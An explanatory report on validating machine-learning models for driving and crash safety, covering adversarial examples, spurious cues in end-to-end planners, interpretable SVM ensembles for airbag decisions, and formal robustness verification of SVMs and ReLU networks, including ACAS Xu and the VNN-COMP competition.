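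Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image network choose the wrong class. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues soon proposed that this happens because many tiny changes add up. For example, a linear score might be a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, with weights that average 0.01 in size. Changing each value by 0.004, about one brightness step out of 256, moves the score by 6 if every change has the same sign as its weight. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.015. Ordinary camera noise will therefore almost never produce an adversarial example, and a random test set will almost never contain one. The same arithmetic applies to a linear SVM.

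Current driving models still have this weakness. In *Off the Rails* (2026), nearly invisible changes to the camera images switch a planner from a safe path in its lane to one that ends in a collision. Such changes need a deliberate attacker, so they are poor evidence of how often a car will fail by accident, but they show that a correct answer on one image guarantees very little about almost identical images.

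### Spurious cues in driving models

A spurious cue is something that accompanies the right answer in the training data without causing it. In 2019 Pim de Haan and colleagues described how a model that learned to drive by imitation could rely on the brake indicator light, which predicted braking almost perfectly in the recordings because it came on when the human driver braked.

The car's own speed is a subtler cue. A planner can score well on recorded driving while making little use of its cameras, because the best guess for the next few seconds is usually that the car will continue as before. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that the error of one planner, VAD, rose by over 800% when its speed input was set to zero. This is weak evidence that the planner neglects its cameras, since any planner needs its speed and a false zero would mislead a good one too. More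 worryingly, *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) reports that scrambling the layout of the camera images made the planned path only 1.9% to 4.5% less accurate.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a model that produces a written explanation as well as a planned path. In 144 simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. Yet a simple linear classifier could detect almost perfectly, from the model's internal representation of the images, whether an obstacle was there. The information was available, but it had little effect on the plan. On a separate set of unusual real recordings, removing the car's past speed changed the planned forward motion about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras.

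The written explanations had little effect either. When the researchers turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced the model's explanation with instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate, and also found that the planned paths stayed nearly identical. These explanations could badly mislead an engineer who reads them to find out what the car will do.

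The 58.1% figure describes paths planned at a single moment, and a model that keeps replanning might still brake in time. To check this, Cercola and colleagues ran the model in 24 scenes reconstructed from real recordings and let it replan as the car moved. Adding a stationary car ahead raised the collision rate from about one in four to about four in five, although gentle braking would have avoided the added car. On real recordings that required no braking, only 2.5% of the planned paths ran into an object. A held-out test on ordinary driving would have missed this failure, because human drivers rarely have to brake for a stationary obstacle.

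In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) used a second network to break a planner's internal activity into features. They found that a feature for "car close ahead" influenced the planner's score for obeying traffic lights. Cars often queue at red lights, so this cue works in the recordings, but it is missing when the vehicle is the first to arrive. In another planner, removing the rear camera left the internal features unchanged, which suggests that the planner had not learned to use it.

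*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much SparseDrive's planning stage relies on irrelevant objects by removing road users from its input one at a time. A geometric rule determined which ones could physically affect the car. On average, those that could had 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as those that couldn't. But in a typical frame, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the plan about as much as an average relevant one (0.048 against 0.046). This comparison is somewhat biased against the planner, since it sets the largest of several dozen values against an average. The problem would not have shown up in the standard error score, which changed by less than 0.1 metres when the suspicious objects were suppressed.

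The best objection to the third premise is that engineers can make training depend on safety. *CausalVAD* (2026) retrains a planner to reduce the influence of background context and reports better safety on several datasets. Cercola and colleagues left the model's weights alone and fed the obstacle's exact position into the step that generates the path. This cut the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 58.1% to 14.5%, so the model could already plan a stop. Both remedies show that the premise describes ordinary training and need not always hold.

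However, a team can remove only the cues it suspects. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) offers a partial warning by training as many distinct models as the data allow. A high count shows that the data do not fully define the task, but choosing among the models requires extra information about it. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes such shortcuts as an open problem in end-to-end driving. It also says it is unclear whether planners that use language do better because they reason about causes or because language gives them new shortcuts.

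### Can engineers check every input?

A computer that checks a billion combinations a second would need about 3,200 years to check the 10²⁰ in the grid. A small raw colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Verification tools can cover whole ranges of inputs at once, but verification is computationally hard in general.

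If a model has few inputs, however, its designers can rule out such surprises by testing every input it can receive. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, studied networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. These networks take a handful of numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Jia and Rinard added a step that rounds each number to a fixed grid before the network uses it, so the set of possible inputs is finite and a computer can run the network on all of them. Five inputs with 100 levels each would give 10 billion cases, which take less than three hours at a million a second. The result covers every possible flight situation because the rounding remains in place during operation.

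*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the method to the motion of the aircraft. It divides the possible positions and speeds into small cells and works backwards from collisions to check whether the network could lead to one. An early prototype was unsafe, a surprise that engineers found through this exhaustive check.

The method suits a vehicle function with a few numerical inputs, such as one that sets a following distance from two speeds and a gap, but not one that takes camera images. Engineers also need a way to judge each output. The ACAS Xu networks were a compressed version of a large rule table, so engineers could compare each output with the correct answer in the table, and everyone agrees on what a collision is, but no such table exists for pedestrians in images.

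### Situations that nobody listed

Recorded driving contains very few dangerous moments, so both the training data and the engineers' lists of situations tend to miss them. Hart (2025), in *Robustness of reinforcement learning based autonomous driving technologies*, trained models to follow other vehicles and avoid obstacles. Those that learned from natural driving data did poorly in extreme situations. Manufacturers have also had to recall driverless cars over faults that were discovered only on public roads.

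Training on more data, and more varied data, improves average performance but does not always make copies of a model behave more alike. Hart generated artificial training situations with many more dangerous moments, and reports that the resulting models coped with situations quite unlike those in training. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image network that had first learned from another dataset of about 300 million images. Its accuracy on pixelated photographs was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network, and the standard deviation between copies fell from 2.4 to 0.8 percentage points. On low-contrast photographs, accuracy rose from 9.1% to 46.2%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 0.8 to 1.9 points.

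Someone still has to think of the situations to generate. Engineers can measure and reduce the effect of a hazard they have thought of, such as mud on the cameras. *PriorEye* (2026) found that severe mud cut a planner's performance by 53.2%, and reduced the loss to 32.5% by adding stored information about the location. Engineers can't run the same experiment for a hazard nobody has thought of. A narrow operational design domain reduces the number of such hazards, but unexpected events, such as a sofa falling off a lorry, can happen on any road.

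### Uncertainty about the model and about the world

A common reply to this argument is that a trained model's behaviour is not mysterious, because the model is deterministic. An SVM or an ordinary neural network is a fixed function, so anyone can find its output for any input by running it. Some recent planners, including Alpamayo-1.5, draw several possible paths at random, but an engineer can fix the random seed or run the planner many times.

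An engineer who is unsure which command the car will compute from a particular image of a sofa can find out in a fraction of a second by running the model. Running the model will not show whether a sofa will ever appear on the road, what it will look like in the evening sun, or whether braking or swerving would then be safer. Surprises happen when the engineer is uncertain about both the road and the model, because nobody has run the model on an input that nobody expected.

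The strongest reply accepts the five premises, at least for models that use cameras, and denies that they matter much. Safety requires a low enough risk, which doesn't depend on predicting every failure. An insurer can't predict which houses will burn down but can estimate how many will. For a vehicle, the expected number of accidents per trip is:

risk = Σₛ pₛfₛ + u·fᵤ

The sum covers the listed kinds of situation, where pₛ is how often kind s occurs per trip and fₛ is the chance that the vehicle has an accident in that situation. The last term covers unlisted kinds, where u is how often a trip includes one and fᵤ is the chance of an accident in it.

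Statisticians can estimate u from the records of past trips. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, in which u is roughly the number of kinds recorded exactly once, divided by the number of trips. This resembles the support-vector bound, which leaves out one training example at a time. A kind that occurs on only one trip would have been new if that trip had been missing from the records. If a million trips contain 200 such kinds, about one trip in 5,000 will bring something new.

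The same 200 cases also give an upper limit for fᵤ, provided the model was not trained on them. If the vehicle handled all 200 safely, the 3/n rule puts fᵤ below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Multiplying this by 1 in 5,000 gives at most about three accidents per million trips from unlisted situations. A fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day could still have one such accident about every three days, and nobody could describe the accident in advance.

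These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how finely the engineers divide situations into kinds. The calculation also assumes that future trips resemble past ones, which stops being true when a new sort of electric scooter goes on sale. It applies only to one fixed model. Any sensible team would want to add the 200 rare recordings to its training data, but it could then no longer use them to test the new model, and collecting 200 more at the old rate would take another million trips.

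## Is a support vector machine easier to validate than a neural network?

In the late 2000s, researchers at Siemens and the University of Magdeburg developed a way to use support vector machines for decisions such as when to fire an airbag. Nusser, Otte and colleagues write in *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements* that a frontal crash leaves 15 to 30 milliseconds for this decision. A car at 50 km/h travels about 40 cm in 30 milliseconds. Firing late can leave the occupants severely injured, and nobody can correct a wrong decision because an airbag fires only once.

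Crash recordings are scarce. Even if a manufacturer could set aside 300 for a held-out test and the classifier got every one right, the error rate could still be as high as 1% by the 3/n rule. The recordings also leave most of the input space empty. Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann's *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications* shows an SVM with two inputs that performs acceptably on its data but changes its decision in an area that contains no data. With a Gaussian kernel, the offset alone determines the class far from the support vectors. An engineer can see the fault on a flat plot because the SVM has only two inputs, but no plot will reveal the same fault in a classifier with 20 inputs.

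### Submodels small enough to plot

Nusser and colleagues therefore build the classifier from several SVMs, each of which uses only two or three of the inputs. Suppose an airbag unit has 20 inputs and two classes, "fire" and "do not fire". The method then works like this:

1. The engineers choose a preferred class, which no submodel may misclassify on the training data. Here they choose "do not fire".
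2. A program searches the 190 possible pairs of inputs for the SVM that recognises the most crashes without a false alarm. To prevent false alarms, training penalises them more heavily than missed crashes.
3. The program sets aside the crashes that this submodel recognised. It trains the next submodel on the missed crashes and all the "do not fire" examples.
4. It repeats this until no crashes are left or no further submodel helps.
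5. An expert examines a plot of each submodel. If a decision looks wrong in an area without data, the engineers change the settings or choose another pair of inputs.

On the road, the airbag fires if any submodel outputs "fire".

A submodel that uses only peak deceleration and change of speed ignores the other 18 inputs. Its plot therefore shows its behaviour for every possible input, provided that the axes cover the full range of the sensors. Nobody can check a model with many inputs this completely. However, false alarms can add up across submodels, so ten that each fire wrongly in 0.1% of harmless events could together do so in up to 1% of them.

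Nusser and colleagues demonstrate the method on Cubes, an artificial dataset with three inputs. Class 0 is a cluster of 100 points around the origin. Class 1 has 150 points in three clusters, each centred one unit along a different axis. With Class 0 as the preferred class, the first submodel uses inputs 1 and 2 and misses 53 points of Class 1. Most of these presumably come from the third cluster, which differs from Class 0 only in input 3 and so overlaps it in inputs 1 and 2. The second submodel uses inputs 2 and 3 and reduces the misses to four. Neither submodel misclassifies a point of Class 0. These results are for the training data, and the example includes no held-out test.

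If Class 1 is the preferred class, two-input submodels can't solve the problem, because one of the Class 1 clusters lies on top of Class 0 in every plot. For an airbag, engineers could then rule out false alarms on the training data but not missed crashes. To get round this, the researchers train a small neural network with one hidden unit for each pair of inputs, and use the most helpful units as extra inputs. In Cubes, a unit that combines inputs 2 and 3 is enough. A single SVM that uses this unit and input 1 recognises all of Class 1 and misclassifies four points of Class 0. The expert then has two plots to check, one for the SVM and one for the new input.

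### How far can an expert's approval be trusted?

With interpretable submodels, an expert can confirm that each plot agrees with what engineers know about crashes. This doesn't guarantee that the learned solution is correct, although Nusser claims it does in his doctoral thesis, *Robust learning in safety-related domains* (2009). Engineers' knowledge is imperfect, and Nusser and colleagues give this as one reason for using machine learning. The method still makes sense because it is easier to recognise an absurd boundary than to draw a good one. An expert who couldn't write down the exact firing threshold would notice at once if a submodel fired in a moderate crash but not in a more severe one, but would probably miss a boundary that was slightly wrong in a plausible place.

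The researchers report that a safety-related application in automotive electronics has used the approach successfully, but they give no figures from the field. The application is still a useful example of SVMs being used outside the laboratory.

A real airbag unit has more than two options. It can tighten the seat belts, inflate the front airbag to 70% or 100%, or fire the side, knee or curtain airbags. Common ways of combining two-class models can then produce contradictions, as Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann point out in *Verifiable Ensembles of Low-Dimensional Submodels for Multi-class Problems with Imbalanced Misclassification Costs* (2009). For example, one model might select 70% inflation over none, another 100% over 70%, and a third none over 100%. The researchers avoid this by ranking the possible mistakes in order of severity.

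*Machine Learning Techniques for Time Series Classification* uses other models for the same task. It detects and categorises crashes with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and with interpretable classifiers built from radial basis functions, a family that includes the Gaussian kernel. Learned models can also help design restraint systems. In *Accelerated Virtual Evaluation of Restraint System Performance for Vehicle Occupants*, Plaschkies (2025) trained models to predict the result of a crash simulation for an occupant with one body shape from a simulation of the same car with a differently shaped occupant. Mistakes are much less dangerous at the design stage, because engineers can run the full simulation or crash a real car before they sell the design.

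### The price in accuracy

Restricting each submodel to a few inputs can make it less accurate. In an extreme case, the right decision might depend on whether an odd or even number of three switches is on. Any two of the switches give no information about the answer, so no collection of two-input submodels can learn it. Crash decisions are unlikely to follow this pattern, but they could plausibly depend in a milder way on three or four inputs at once, and the submodels would capture only part of that dependence. Nusser and colleagues accept that complex models do better on the available data, and regard the extra work of verifying them as the drawback.

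In *Safe and Interpretable Machine Learning*, Otte (2013) proposes a compromise for models that output a number, as a controller does. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, first finds a formula that an expert can read and verify. A second, less transparent model then makes the output more accurate, but it can change the formula's result by no more than a fixed limit. If the formula gives a steering angle of 5° and the limit is 1°, the command stays between 4° and 6°, whatever the second model outputs. Engineers then only have to show that the formula is safe with an error of up to 1°. The limit also restricts how much the second model can improve a poor formula's accuracy.

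### Proving that a decision will not change

Many SVMs need more input variables than can be plotted. For these, engineers can try to prove local robustness, which means that the decision stays the same for every input within a given distance of one example. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) presents a tool for this called SAVer. It calculates a range that is certain to contain the SVM's score for every input in a box around the example. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the decision can't change. If the range includes zero, the result is inconclusive, because the range may contain scores that no input in the box produces.

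They illustrate the calculation with an SVM that has two inputs and four support vectors. Its kernel is the square of the dot product, so its score is:

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ(sᵢ · x)² + 3.33

Here sᵢ is a support vector, and cᵢ is its signed weight. The example to check is (5, 1), and each coordinate may change by up to 1, so the box runs from 4 to 6 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 2 in the second.

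| Support vector | Signed weight | Range of the squared dot product | Corner of the box where the term is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 7) | +0.000536 | 1,024 to 3,844 | (4, 0) |
| (10, −4) | −0.00378 | 1,024 to 3,600 | (6, 0) |
| (8, 1) | −0.000923 | 1,024 to 2,500 | (6, 2) |
| (9, −5) | +0.00417 | 676 to 2,916 | (4, 2) |

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds the range of each term separately and adds the ranges. The total runs from −9.23 to 12.74, which includes zero, so it proves nothing. The lower limit is far too pessimistic because it adds the lowest values of the four terms, which occur at four different corners, and no single input can be at all four.

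Affine arithmetic avoids much of this error by recording how each term depends on the inputs. It writes the inputs as 5 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ can each be anything from −1 to 1. The dot product with the first support vector is then 47 + 8ε₁ + 7ε₂, and its square is:

2,209 + 752ε₁ + 658ε₂ + (8ε₁ + 7ε₂)²

The tool keeps the parts proportional to ε₁ and ε₂ and replaces the squared remainder with a range. It can then add up the ε₁ parts of all four terms before it applies the range of ε₁. After multiplication by the weights, these parts are about +0.40, −3.48, −0.61 and +3.00. They mostly cancel, leaving −0.68, but interval arithmetic can't use this cancellation.

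Ranzato and Zanella obtain a final score range of 0.20 to 3.07, which is entirely positive, so the decision is the same throughout the box. Their calculation takes the smallest value of each squared remainder from the corners of the box, although the remainder is zero at the centre. Correcting this widens the range to about 0.13 to 3.25, which is still entirely positive. The true scores run from about 0.9 to 2.3, so even affine arithmetic gives a range about twice as wide as the true one.

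Affine arithmetic is not always better than interval arithmetic. In another of their examples, intervals give −4 to 16 and affine forms give −6 to 14. SAVer therefore calculates both ranges for a nonlinear kernel and keeps the overlap, which in this example is −4 to 14.

### Exact answers for linear SVMs

With a linear SVM, plain intervals already give the exact range, because each input appears only once in the score w·x + b. If every input may change by up to δ, the decision is certain to stay the same when:

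|w·x + b| > δ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

For example, suppose an SVM has weights 0.5 and −2 and gives an input a score of 1.2. If each coordinate can change by at most δ = 0.4, the score can change by at most 0.4 × (0.5 + 2) = 1.0, so the decision stays the same. If δ = 0.5, the score can change by 1.25, which is enough to reverse the decision. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5 produces such a reversal. The method is complete because it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

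The same arithmetic can prove properties of much larger regions, including ones that engineers specify without reference to any training example. Suppose a linear SVM fires an airbag when 0.5a + v exceeds 20, where a is the peak deceleration in g and v is the change of speed in km/h. The engineers want to be sure that it never fires when both are 10 or less. The highest score in that region is 0.5 × 10 + 10 = 15, so the airbag never fires there.

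Completeness is easily lost with more than two classes. One common method trains a separate SVM to score each class and chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose class A scores 3 and class B scores 2 on one input, and A scores 1 and B scores 0.5 on another. A scores higher both times, but a tool that calculates a separate range for each class gets 1 to 3 for A and 0.5 to 2 for B. Because the ranges overlap, the tool can't confirm that A always scores higher. For linear SVMs, an engineer can avoid this by calculating the range of the difference between the two scores, because that difference is also linear.

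The other common method trains an SVM for every pair of classes and has the SVMs vote. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes in which class 5 beats classes 1 and 2 on one input and classes 3 and 4 on another, so it gets only two votes each time. A tool that records only the possible winners of each pair has to allow for class 5 getting all four votes at once, so it can't rule out a win for class 5, even if each of its two-class results is exact.

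### Results on images

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They compared its results with published ones for two neural networks that other researchers had checked with a tool called DeepPoly. The comparison used the first 100 test images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of images for which each tool proved that the decision could not change.

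| Largest change to each pixel | Gaussian SVM | Polynomial SVM (degree 9) | Network trained to resist attacks | Network with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

This comparison is only weak evidence in favour of SVMs. The researchers had to read the network figures off charts. A low figure can mean that the network is fragile or that the tool's ranges are too wide, and the table doesn't show which. The perfect score comes from at most 100 images, so by the 3/n rule, about 3% of such images could still fail. A change of 0.03 is only about eight brightness steps out of 255, far less than the effect of a shadow or a dirty lens.

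A robust decision can also be wrong, since an SVM can make the same mistake throughout a box. Ranzato and Zanella ran SAVer on images that the SVM had misclassified to check how often this happens. SAVer proved the decision constant much less often for these images than for correctly classified ones. Wrong decisions therefore tended to be less stable, at least on digits, which suggests that an engineer could use instability as a warning sign.

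In another experiment, SVMs trained on more images had lower provable robustness, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. Another possible cause is that larger training sets usually produce more support vectors, each of which adds some error to the calculated range. This could lower provable robustness even if the SVMs were no less robust.

Verification time grows in proportion to the number of support vectors. Plain intervals took a few milliseconds per image, and affine arithmetic took at most half a second. But an affine form needs a coefficient for every input, and the digit images have only 784 pixels. With the same number of support vectors, a small colour image with 150,528 values would take about 340 times as long, or up to three minutes. Checking 1,000 such images could take two days, which would be practical for a manufacturer, but the ranges might be too wide to prove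 anything.

### Treating the SVM as a neural network

In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) wrote that they knew of no other verification method for SVMs. Most of the methods they reviewed were for neural networks. An engineer who chooses an SVM for its simplicity therefore has fewer tools for checking it.

*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) presents a later tool, SDVer, which rewrites the SVM as a neural network and applies a technique developed for such networks. The network needs one hidden layer for a polynomial kernel and two for a Gaussian kernel. In the Gaussian case, the first layer squares the difference between the input and each support vector in every coordinate, and the second adds up these squares and applies the exponential function.

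SDVer searches for the lowest score that any input in the box can produce, counting a score as positive if it supports the original decision. This is hard to calculate exactly, so the tool relaxes the equations that connect the layers and adds a penalty for violating them. For any choice of penalties, the relaxed problem has a minimum no higher than the true one. The tool adjusts the penalties to raise this minimum. If it rises above zero, this proves that the decision is the same for every input in the box.

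Liu and colleagues compared the two tools on four pairs of classes, including the digits 4 versus 9 and shirts versus coats. SDVer matched SAVer on linear SVMs, did as well or slightly better on polynomial ones, and proved robustness for considerably more images with Gaussian kernels. SDVer handles only two classes and is no faster. Both tools checked the same SVMs, so the additional proofs show that some of SAVer's "don't know" results were due to the tool rather than a fragile SVM.

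In this form, the first hidden layer of a Gaussian SVM has one unit for each pair of an input and a support vector. With 1,000 support vectors, that is 784,000 units for a digit and about 150 million for the small colour image. The connections are simple and the weights have a clear origin, but a verifier still has to follow the possible values through every unit.

### Regions with a statistical guarantee

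A robustness proof covers a small box around one example. In 2025 Alberto Carlevaro and colleagues described SVMs with a "safe" region larger than such a box and a statistical limit on how often an unsafe situation falls inside the region. A simplified version needs only the 3/n rule. Suppose an SVM scores traffic situations, and a high score means the car can safely keep its current distance from the vehicle ahead. The engineers collect n unsafe situations not used in training and set the threshold at their highest score. The car treats a situation as safe only if its score is above this threshold.

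None of the n examples scores above the threshold, so the error limit for a test with no errors applies, even though the same examples were used to set the threshold. With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of unsafe situations will score above it, or about 0.1% for 3,000 examples.

A single unusual example can push the threshold so high that the car treats almost nothing as safe. The engineers can decide in advance to use the second-highest score instead, which raises the limit to about 4.7/n, as one error does in a held-out test. With a Gaussian kernel, a threshold above the offset also usefully makes the car treat every situation far from the support vectors as unsafe.

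Like any held-out test, this one needs independent examples from the situations the car will meet, and its average can hide a rare kind of example that scores above the threshold every time. The argument does not depend on the SVM's formula, so engineers can do the same with a neural network's score.

### What makes a model easy to check?

The airbag method does not depend on SVMs either. Its advantage comes from using so few inputs. A neural network with two inputs fits on a plot just as well, and an expert could approve or reject it in the same way.

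Linear SVMs have the advantage that exact proofs remain possible with thousands of inputs, but models that large are hard to interpret. The pedestrian detector of Dalal and Triggs gave its linear SVM 3,780 edge measurements for each image window. An engineer can calculate exactly how much these measurements can change before the decision changes, but no expert could predict from the 3,780 weights whether the detector will recognise a child behind a pushchair.

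A kernel SVM that works directly on camera images has neither advantage. Nobody can plot it, and verification tools have to approximate it much as they approximate a network. There is also no specification of a pedestrian to check it against. Its training is still reproducible, and engineers can look up which stored images contributed most to a decision, but these benefits help more with auditing a failure than with predicting one. Accuracy is also a problem. Ranzato and Zanella cite an average accuracy of 95.4% for SVMs on handwritten digits and 87.4% on equally small pictures of clothing, and street scenes are much harder than either.

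Engineers can make the SVM's task easier by designing features for it, as Dalal and Triggs did, but they then have to validate the features too. A proof might show that the decision stays the same when every edge measurement changes by 0.01, but not which changes to the image affect the measurements that little. Dalal and Triggs corrected their measurements for local contrast, which amplifies both faint edges and camera noise in dark areas. The same amount of noise can therefore have a negligible effect at noon and a large one at dusk. To account for this, the engineers would have to start the range calculation at the pixels and carry it through the feature code, and the ranges would widen at each step.

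Engineers write feature code to a specification, so they can review and test it as ordinary software under ISO 26262. These tests can show that the code measures edges correctly, but not that edges are the right thing to measure. If a person in a dark coat in front of a hedge produces nearly the same measurements as the hedge alone, no classifier can reliably detect the person from those measurements.

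## What can be proved about a neural network, and at what cost?

Most verification tools are for neural networks, and they can check much more than whether a decision stays the same near one example. An engineer gives the tool, called a verifier, a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier tries to determine whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. It proves that none does, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

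In a local robustness query, the region is a small box around one example, and the forbidden outputs are any that score another class highest. Other queries need no example. For a network that sets a car's following distance, the region could be all speeds above 50 km/h and the forbidden outputs all distances below 15 metres.

### Two queries worked by hand

A very small network has one input and two ReLU units:

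y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and any y above 1.5 is forbidden. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 for each unit's output and therefore 2 for y, which is too high to rule out a forbidden value. The bound is loose because the first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, so they never reach 1 together.

Splitting the region at x = 0 solves the problem. In the left half, the first unit outputs zero and the second outputs −x. In the right half, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs zero. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property because the two halves cover the whole region.

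A better bounding method makes this split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the two lines are added, the x terms cancel and leave 1, so y can't exceed 1. The affine arithmetic used for SVMs allows the same kind of cancellation.

Straight lines are not always enough. A second network limits a command to 0.5:

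y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Its output is zero for negative x, equals x up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 after that. Suppose the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6 for x between −1 and 1. Intervals give an upper bound of 1. For a bound based on lines, the verifier needs a line above the first unit and a line below the second, because the second is subtracted. Any line α(x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 lies below the second unit, so:

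y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is largest at one end of the range, and it equals 1 − α/2 at x = 1 and 1.5α at x = −1. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives a bound of 0.75, which is still above 0.6, so the verifier has to split the range once, at x = 0. For x below zero, both units output zero, so y is zero. For x above zero, the first unit outputs x, and choosing α = 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is below 0.6 and completes the proof.

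Branch and bound repeats these steps automatically. The verifier bounds the output over the whole region, and if the bound doesn't prove the property, it splits the region and bounds each part. It discards the parts it has proved, tests some inputs in the others for counterexamples, and splits again. When a network has only a few inputs, verifiers often split the input ranges. Halving the ranges of five inputs once gives only 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a tiny colour image gives 2³⁰⁷². For images, verifiers therefore usually split on a ReLU unit, treating positive and negative inputs to the unit as separate cases.

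### Why the worst case is hard

A ReLU unit is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative within the region. Once every unit is decided, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly gives an exact answer. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases to check, so n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Twenty can produce about a million cases and forty about a trillion, which would take 35 years to check at 1,000 cases a second.

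Verifiers rarely need to examine so many cases. A good bound can rule out thousands at once, and many can't occur at all. In the first example, both units are undecided, but they can never be positive together. A single layer of 50 units has about 10¹⁵ conceivable combinations, but with five inputs at most 2.4 million can occur. This is one reason networks with few inputs are much easier to verify.

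In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, and proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. One is deciding whether a logical formula can be true, and a network can represent such a formula directly.

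The condition "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, can be encoded as the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. If a formula requires several such conditions to hold together, a network can use one unit for each, and their outputs add up to zero only when the formula is true. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, but x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring the sum of this expression over all inputs to be zero excludes those values. A verifier that determines whether both sums can be zero at once therefore determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

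*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers that included 100 queries of this kind. The largest have 100 variables, or about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false, yet three verifiers solved all 100 queries. A fourth, PyRAT, found all 50 counterexamples but only 9 of the 50 proofs. A proof has to cover every case, while a single input is enough for a counterexample.

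Katz and colleagues' result concerns the hardest queries as networks grow, so it does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. But unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt, no verifier can guarantee a quick answer for every network. A manufacturer that relies on verification therefore needs a plan for queries that get no answer.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

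Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise a drone how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLU units in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

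The researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Another is that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

A property must be stated in exact numbers before a verifier can check it, which can make it much narrower than it sounds. In the second property, the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and both speeds are at least 960 feet per second. The two aircraft would meet in less than a second. A proof of this property does not cover the same encounter at 5,000 feet, where a turn would be more useful.

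The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for 186 queries in total. In 2025 three verifiers answered all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per query. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows that engineers can run one of the three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, on these networks from within commercial software.

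Of the 186 queries, 139 ended in a proof and 47 in a counterexample. Most of the counterexamples were to the property about distant, slower aircraft. A counterexample to this property is not necessarily dangerous, since it may only mean that the drone is advised to turn unnecessarily. The engineers have to decide whether to change the network or the property.

### What an answer means

No automatic tool can decide for every computer program whether it is correct. Urban and Miné explain that a tool has to give up full automation, restrict itself to certain programs, or sometimes fail to prove that a correct program is correct. Complete verification is possible for ordinary ReLU networks because they are a restricted kind of program, with no loops and a finite number of linear pieces.

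A sound verifier never declares a false property proven. A complete one always finds either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. Verifiers in the competition differ in both respects:

- nnenum is complete for ReLU networks, because it can keep splitting until it reaches exact linear cases.
- SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, then calculates bounds without splitting. If the bounds are too wide, it returns "unknown", so it is incomplete.
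- SobolBox runs the network on sampled inputs and searches for the highest and lowest outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds. Its developer acknowledges that these reports are unsound.

SobolBox can be useful for finding faults, but when it reports that a property holds, that is the result of a thorough test, not a proof.

### Which networks can verifiers handle?

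Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew, leaving seven verifiers. The organisers ran them on 16 regular sets of queries and 9 extended ones. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and an unanswered query scored zero. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best verifier on each set scored 100.

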